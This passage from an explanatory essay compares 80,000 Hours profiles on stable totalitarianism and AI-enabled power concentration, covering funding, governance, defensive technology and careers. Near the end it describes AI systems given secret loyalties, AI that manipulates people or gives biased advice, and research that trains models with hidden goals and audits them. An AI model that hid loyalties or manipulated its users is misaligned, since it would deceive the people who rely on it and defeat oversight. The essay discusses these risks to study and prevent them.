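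A very low rate of escape from totalitarianism would still be terrible. If 1% of free countries became totalitarian each century and 0.1% of totalitarian countries became free, about 91% of countries would be totalitarian at any given time. But people would still sometimes get free, so this might be closer to what Ord calls a dark age than to a permanent loss of humanity's future.

The argument also depends on the risk staying the same. If free countries got better at protecting themselves, so that a 1% risk halved every century, the total would never exceed about 2%. The risk could instead grow, since captured countries might attack or subvert the free ones. But the draft post is right that the danger doesn't end after a hundred years, where Clare's calculation stops.

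## Deciding whether and how to work on it

### How neglected the problem is

Clare wrote that he knew of nobody working directly on stable totalitarianism. Think tanks and research institutes that try to protect democratic institutions help indirectly, because fewer new dictatorships means fewer that could become permanent. Clare guessed that they spent $10 million to $100 million a year on this. He also considered counting a large part of the almost $1.2 trillion that NATO countries spent on their militaries in 2023, since most governments would want to stop a totalitarian superpower.

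Even a thousandth of NATO's spending, $1.2 billion, would far exceed everything else and is twelve times the top of Clare's range. He accepts that if a small fraction of the money goes to things that work, one more person working on the problem matters much less. But he says the pathways he fears most, in which a technological breakthrough brings back large-scale conquest and perhaps permanent rule, "are not on the radar of basically any of the institutions mentioned".

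That reply is about intentions, but an army can deter a conqueror even if nobody in it has thought about how long the conqueror's rule would last. A better reason to exclude most military spending is that Clare thinks the most likely route to stable totalitarianism is the capture of a great power, which tanks do little to prevent. The dictator might even end up controlling the tanks. NATO estimates that its members spent more than $1.4 trillion on core defence in 2025, in 2021 prices, of which Europe and Canada spent $574 billion. A dictator who took over the United States would therefore control more than half of the alliance's spending.

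Clare's range of $10 million to $100 million is plausible for think-tank research, but far too low if it includes groups that support elections, independent media and human rights defenders. The European Endowment for Democracy alone gave €52.4 million to 579 projects in 2025, according to its *EED Annual Report 2025*. The Congressional Research Service's *Democracy and Human Rights Promotion in the Trump Administration's Foreign Policy* (2026) gives $315 million for the National Endowment for Democracy, a private American body that Congress funds, and $2.9 billion for all US democracy assistance in the 2025 fiscal year. Twining (2025), who runs the International Republican Institute, one of the National Endowment for Democracy's core institutes, told a congressional subcommittee in *Written Testimony* that the $2.9 billion was inflated and the true number was about $660 million. Even this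 narrower total is more than six times Clare's upper figure.

Much of the money has since been cut. The Global Democracy Coalition's *When Aid Fades* (2025) reports that the US government cancelled 97% of the awards for democracy, rights, governance and peacebuilding at USAID, its foreign aid agency, and 51% of those at the State Department. The cancelled awards were worth more than $14 billion, presumably spread over several years. Congress set aside $2.175 billion for democracy assistance in 2026, a quarter less than the year before, and the administration has cancelled some of the money Congress approved for earlier years.

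European governments replaced little of this. The European Democracy Hub's *European Democracy Support Annual Review 2025* (Youngs, Viudes Egea and colleagues, 2026) found that the EU was giving priority to protecting democracy within Europe. European donors filled "only a handful of gaps", it adds, while France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the UK cut their own development budgets. The European Commission's proposed budget for 2028 to 2034 guarantees no funding for democracy and human rights, which would end more than thirty years of protected funding. Ordinary democracy work is therefore more neglected than it was when Clare wrote his profile.

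Work on AI and power has grown from almost nothing. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, by Rose Hadshar, counts "a few dozen people" at a handful of organisations, and fewer who do it full-time. In 2026 the full-time number may still have been about a dozen. Hadshar's framing is broader than Clare's, so the increase from Clare's count of zero to her few dozen doesn't mean that dozens of people took up his problem.

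As of September 2025, Hadshar knew of one public grant programme in the area, worth $4 million, although more money was available privately. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration*, which closed on 2 July 2026, offered grants that were typically $100,000 to $2 million a year. Longview also offered to pay individuals while they moved into the field, usually for about three months. A grantmaker at Coefficient (formerly Open Philanthropy), commenting on Hadshar's forum post *New 80k problem profile*, hoped that ten times as many people would be doing useful work on the risk by 2027, which would still be only a few hundred.

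### The case against choosing it

Clare concedes that "maybe nobody's working on this problem for a reason". One possible reason is that the outcome is unlikely. If AI never becomes as powerful as he expects, permanent rule might be impossible. He also doubts that the problem is solvable. Few 80,000 Hours readers can influence the wars, uprisings and successions that brought down past regimes, and trying would be dangerous.

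This is a good reason not to try to overthrow a dictator, but a less convincing objection to prevention. Helping decide who may command a country's autonomous weapons, for example, doesn't require winning a war. However, it is hard to know whether such work has succeeded. Clare estimates a more than 99% chance that no permanent regime appears in the next century, so people could infer very little from the absence of one about whether they had helped.

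Hadshar is also unsure how solvable extreme concentration of power is, mainly because so few people have tried to address it. She is encouraged that nearly everyone has an interest in preventing it, including most of today's powerful people, who could lose out to a rival. But people might not notice it happening in time, and those in authority could remove safeguards that got in their way.

### AI governance

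Clare starts with AI governance because most, and possibly all, plausible routes to a permanent regime depend on advanced AI. People in this field work on laws, norms and international agreements. Clare imagines shared institutions to monitor where developers are building advanced AI, and technology to shut systems down remotely if a dictator got hold of them. He also suggests looking for legal or technical ways to stop one person from controlling a large army of autonomous weapons. The employers he lists include GovAI, the Institute for Law & AI, the Simon Institute and RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center.

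An institution that could switch off other people's AI would be very useful to a tyrant who captured it. Clare acknowledges that his vision of global governance is what makes people worry about an oppressive world government. The institution also wouldn't stop every dictator, since a regime that made its own chips could leave out the mechanism for switching them off.

National regulation has a similar problem. Hadshar points out that closer government oversight of AI companies could make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for government officials. Rules that divide command over autonomous weapons look safer because they limit whoever is in charge without creating a new central authority, but they work only as long as the government obeys them.

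### The risks of global coordination

Caplan fears that people trying to prevent a catastrophe will build the institutions a tyrant needs. In his view, fascism and communism both saw a grave danger to the world and held that only great sacrifices, under totalitarian control, could avert it. Climate change or engineered pandemics could prompt similar movements in future. For example, if a small terrorist group could make a deadly virus, governments might jointly monitor everyone, and a later leader could use the system against political opponents. Caplan argued on Econlib that people who want a world government to handle catastrophic risks could help create a greater threat.

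The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, adds that people who suffered under a world government's policies could not escape them by moving elsewhere. It also expects voters to understand even less about a world government than about national ones.

Hilton's earlier 80,000 Hours profile lists Caplan's remedies, which are to protect individual liberties, spread knowledge of what past totalitarian regimes did, and stop countries from merging into larger unions. Hilton and Clare share Caplan's worry, but they think the world may need more cooperation to deal with catastrophic risks. Neither claims to know how to weigh one danger against the other.

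Some of this disagreement is about institutions that nobody has designed yet, so research could help. Clare suggests identifying which risks require global action and which ones countries can manage separately. He also wants people to design policies that restrict freedom as little as possible, and Hilton wanted ways to make surveillance compatible with privacy and public oversight. An agreement on AI might, for instance, let inspectors check how large data centres are used without letting them read anyone's messages. Clare suggests working in academia (for example at the Mercatus Center, where Caplan works), at think tanks such as Chatham House, or in international organisations.

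This research could most obviously backfire by giving governments an excuse to reject an agreement that would have prevented a disaster. Researchers can reduce that risk by comparing each proposed institution with what would probably happen without it. Caplan doesn't do this when he opposes all political unions. A treaty that lets inspectors visit data centres is very different from a world state with its own police.

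### Defensive technologies

The technologist Vitalik Buterin uses the term "defensive accelerationism" for speeding up technologies that help people protect themselves more than they help attackers. Clare's examples are tools for spotting manipulative content, cybersecurity, encryption, and protective equipment that would make it harder to threaten a country with biological weapons. He admits that the list is short and that he found little work in the area beyond Buterin's essay, and he names no employers. Longview has since offered to fund some related projects, including privacy-preserving alternatives to mass surveillance and AI research assistants for journalists, judges and legislators.

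Many of these technologies would also help people who misuse them. Encryption that hides dissidents from the police also hides criminals. Clare warns that a totalitarian government could use better cybersecurity to block other countries' attempts to disrupt dangerous AI development on its territory. So good cyber defences could defeat the remote shutdown technology he recommends under AI governance.

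Favouring defence also has a more general problem. If every country could easily defend itself, no regime could conquer the world, but nobody could liberate a country under permanent totalitarian rule either. Technologies that protect individuals from their own government avoid this problem, so encryption is a better choice here than most military defences. Clare also suggests studying the dangers of surveillance and autonomous weapons, which is probably less likely to help a dictator than building new tools.

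### Democratic institutions

Clare's last suggestion is to stop democracies from sliding towards authoritarianism, so that fewer countries could become totalitarian and gain a decisive advantage through AI. Researchers at V-Dem, Freedom House and Stanford's Center on Democracy, Development and the Rule of Law study how democracies weaken and what protects them. Clare also lists the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and the Center for Strategic and International Studies.

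Clare took his count of 91 democracies from an earlier edition of V-Dem's data. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 87 democracies and 92 autocracies at the end of 2025. Of the autocracies, 35 are closed, still about a fifth of all countries.

The drop from 91 to 87 democracies may not be real. V-Dem recalculates its data for all years with each release, and 21 countries are so close to the dividing line that the true number could be from 74 to 95. The direction of change is clearer. By V-Dem's count, 44 countries are becoming more autocratic and 18 more democratic, compared with 12 and 27 in 2005.

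Counting countries also doesn't show how many people live under autocracy. Nord and colleagues put the share at 74%, up from 50% in 2005, largely because some of the most populous countries, including India, are now classed as autocracies. The most important change for Clare's argument is probably in the United States, which leads the world in AI. For the first time in more than fifty years, V-Dem does not class it as a liberal democracy. It remains an electoral democracy, and its elections were largely unaffected in 2025, but its score for how well Congress constrains the president fell by a third in one year.

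Most democracy aid goes to countries that don't lead in AI. The largest allocations in the EU's human rights and democracy programme for 2025 to 2027 include €10 million for Ukraine, €8 million for Turkey and €4.5 million for Colombia. This money may do a lot of good, but none of those countries is likely to dominate the world with AI. Someone who specifically wants to prevent stable totalitarianism would have more reason to work on limits on executive power in a country that leads in AI.

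Support for democracy can also leave local groups vulnerable to funding cuts. Nearly half of the organisations that the Global Democracy Coalition surveyed had relied on the United States for at least half of their budgets, and US cuts forced many to lay off staff or suspend programmes. Governments in El Salvador, Peru and Georgia took advantage of weakened civil society to bring back restrictive "foreign agent" laws. Governments may also use democracy work to help their political allies. The Congressional Research Service cites media reports that the Trump administration has explored funding ideologically aligned think tanks in Western Europe. Longview excludes partisan proposals and any that aim to influence elections.

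### How Hadshar's advice differs

Hadshar describes several ways AI could concentrate power, each of which would make the others easier. A small group could seize power directly, for example by making military AI secretly loyal to them. They could become so rich that the government depended on taxes from their AI companies and no longer had much financial reason to serve the public. AI could also make it harder for everyone else to understand what was happening, through biased advice or deliberate manipulation.

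Hadshar's proposals focus much more than Clare's on AI companies and the systems they build. Some had already appeared in *AI-enabled power grabs*, the short 80,000 Hours profile that hers replaced. That profile called for companies to monitor how their own staff use powerful models, and for military AI to require several independent authorisations before extreme actions. Hadshar recommends training AI to obey the law, auditing models for secret loyalties, protecting whistleblowers and building data centres in democracies outside the United States. She also wants AI tools that help people reason and coordinate. Her list overlaps with Clare's on AI governance and defensive technology, but doesn't include research on world government or general support for democratic institutions.

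These tasks are better defined than most of Clare's, and some are easier to test. Researchers can give a model a hidden goal and see whether an auditor finds it. They have already trained models with hidden goals, though so far these have been basic and easy to detect. A successful audit would give researchers some evidence about whether their methods were improving, but someone might still be able to hide a loyalty in a more advanced system.

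The proposals do less about dictators who are already in power. A government that wants its AI to be loyal to the ruler won't invite auditors to look for that loyalty. Longview plans to concentrate on democratic countries because it thinks authoritarian governments' use of AI is much harder to influence, though it is open to proposals. That focus leaves out much of Clare's scenario in which an existing regime entrenches itself using AI it has bought, copied or stolen. Better security at AI companies would make theft harder, and Longview also wants democracies to keep well ahead of authoritarian rivals in computing power. But a large enough lead could become a decisive advantage for whoever later took over the leading democracy.

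One commenter on Hadshar's forum post objected that she had left out the best option, a ban on superintelligent AI until people know how to make it safe. Hadshar replied that less advanced AI might be enough to concentrate power dangerously, so a ban might have to begin quite soon and cover much more of AI development. In her profile, she also considers whether concentrated power could have benefits. An AI developer without competitors would have less reason to cut corners on safety, and a single dominant country would face no great-power war. But the race to become that developer or country might be extremely dangerous, and Hadshar does not know whether concentrated power would increase or reduce other AI risks overall.

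80,000 Hours gives the problem Hadshar writes about its highest rating, but she advises most readers to keep the risk in mind rather than work on it directly. There are few jobs and no proven solutions, and clumsy efforts could make things worse by giving ambitious people ideas or making rivals think they had to seize power first. She prefers the term "power concentration" to "power grabs" because it sounds less hostile, and favours audits and transparency over detailed descriptions of how someone could take control. Longview's priorities do include this kind of threat modelling, but it requires applicants to consider how others might misuse their work.

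For people who are well placed, Hadshar thinks the problem is "pretty likely to be your best option". These might include the kinds of people Longview says it would like to fund, such as AI researchers, legal scholars, economists, investigative journalists, and former military officers and civil servants who understand how governments buy and oversee AI. An engineer at an AI company could also help without changing jobs by noticing when a new policy would give a few executives exclusive access to the best models.

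Clare's rating was lower, but his practical advice was similar. He recommended the problem mainly to people who thought the risk was greater than he did or who were especially well placed to help. The biggest difference is timing. Clare spread the risk over a century, while Longview thinks hard-to-reverse steps could happen within five years and wants projects that produce something useful within months. On that view, a lawyer who already knows military procurement has a much stronger case for starting now than a student who would need a decade to become an expert on democratic institutions.

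Hadshar doesn't know which route to concentrated power matters most, and many proposals would help with only one. She suggests that requiring transparency about who is using which AI capabilities, and with how much computing power, could help against several routes. Such requirements are probably the best place to start for someone without a strong view about whether to fear a president, a company or a foreign dictator most.
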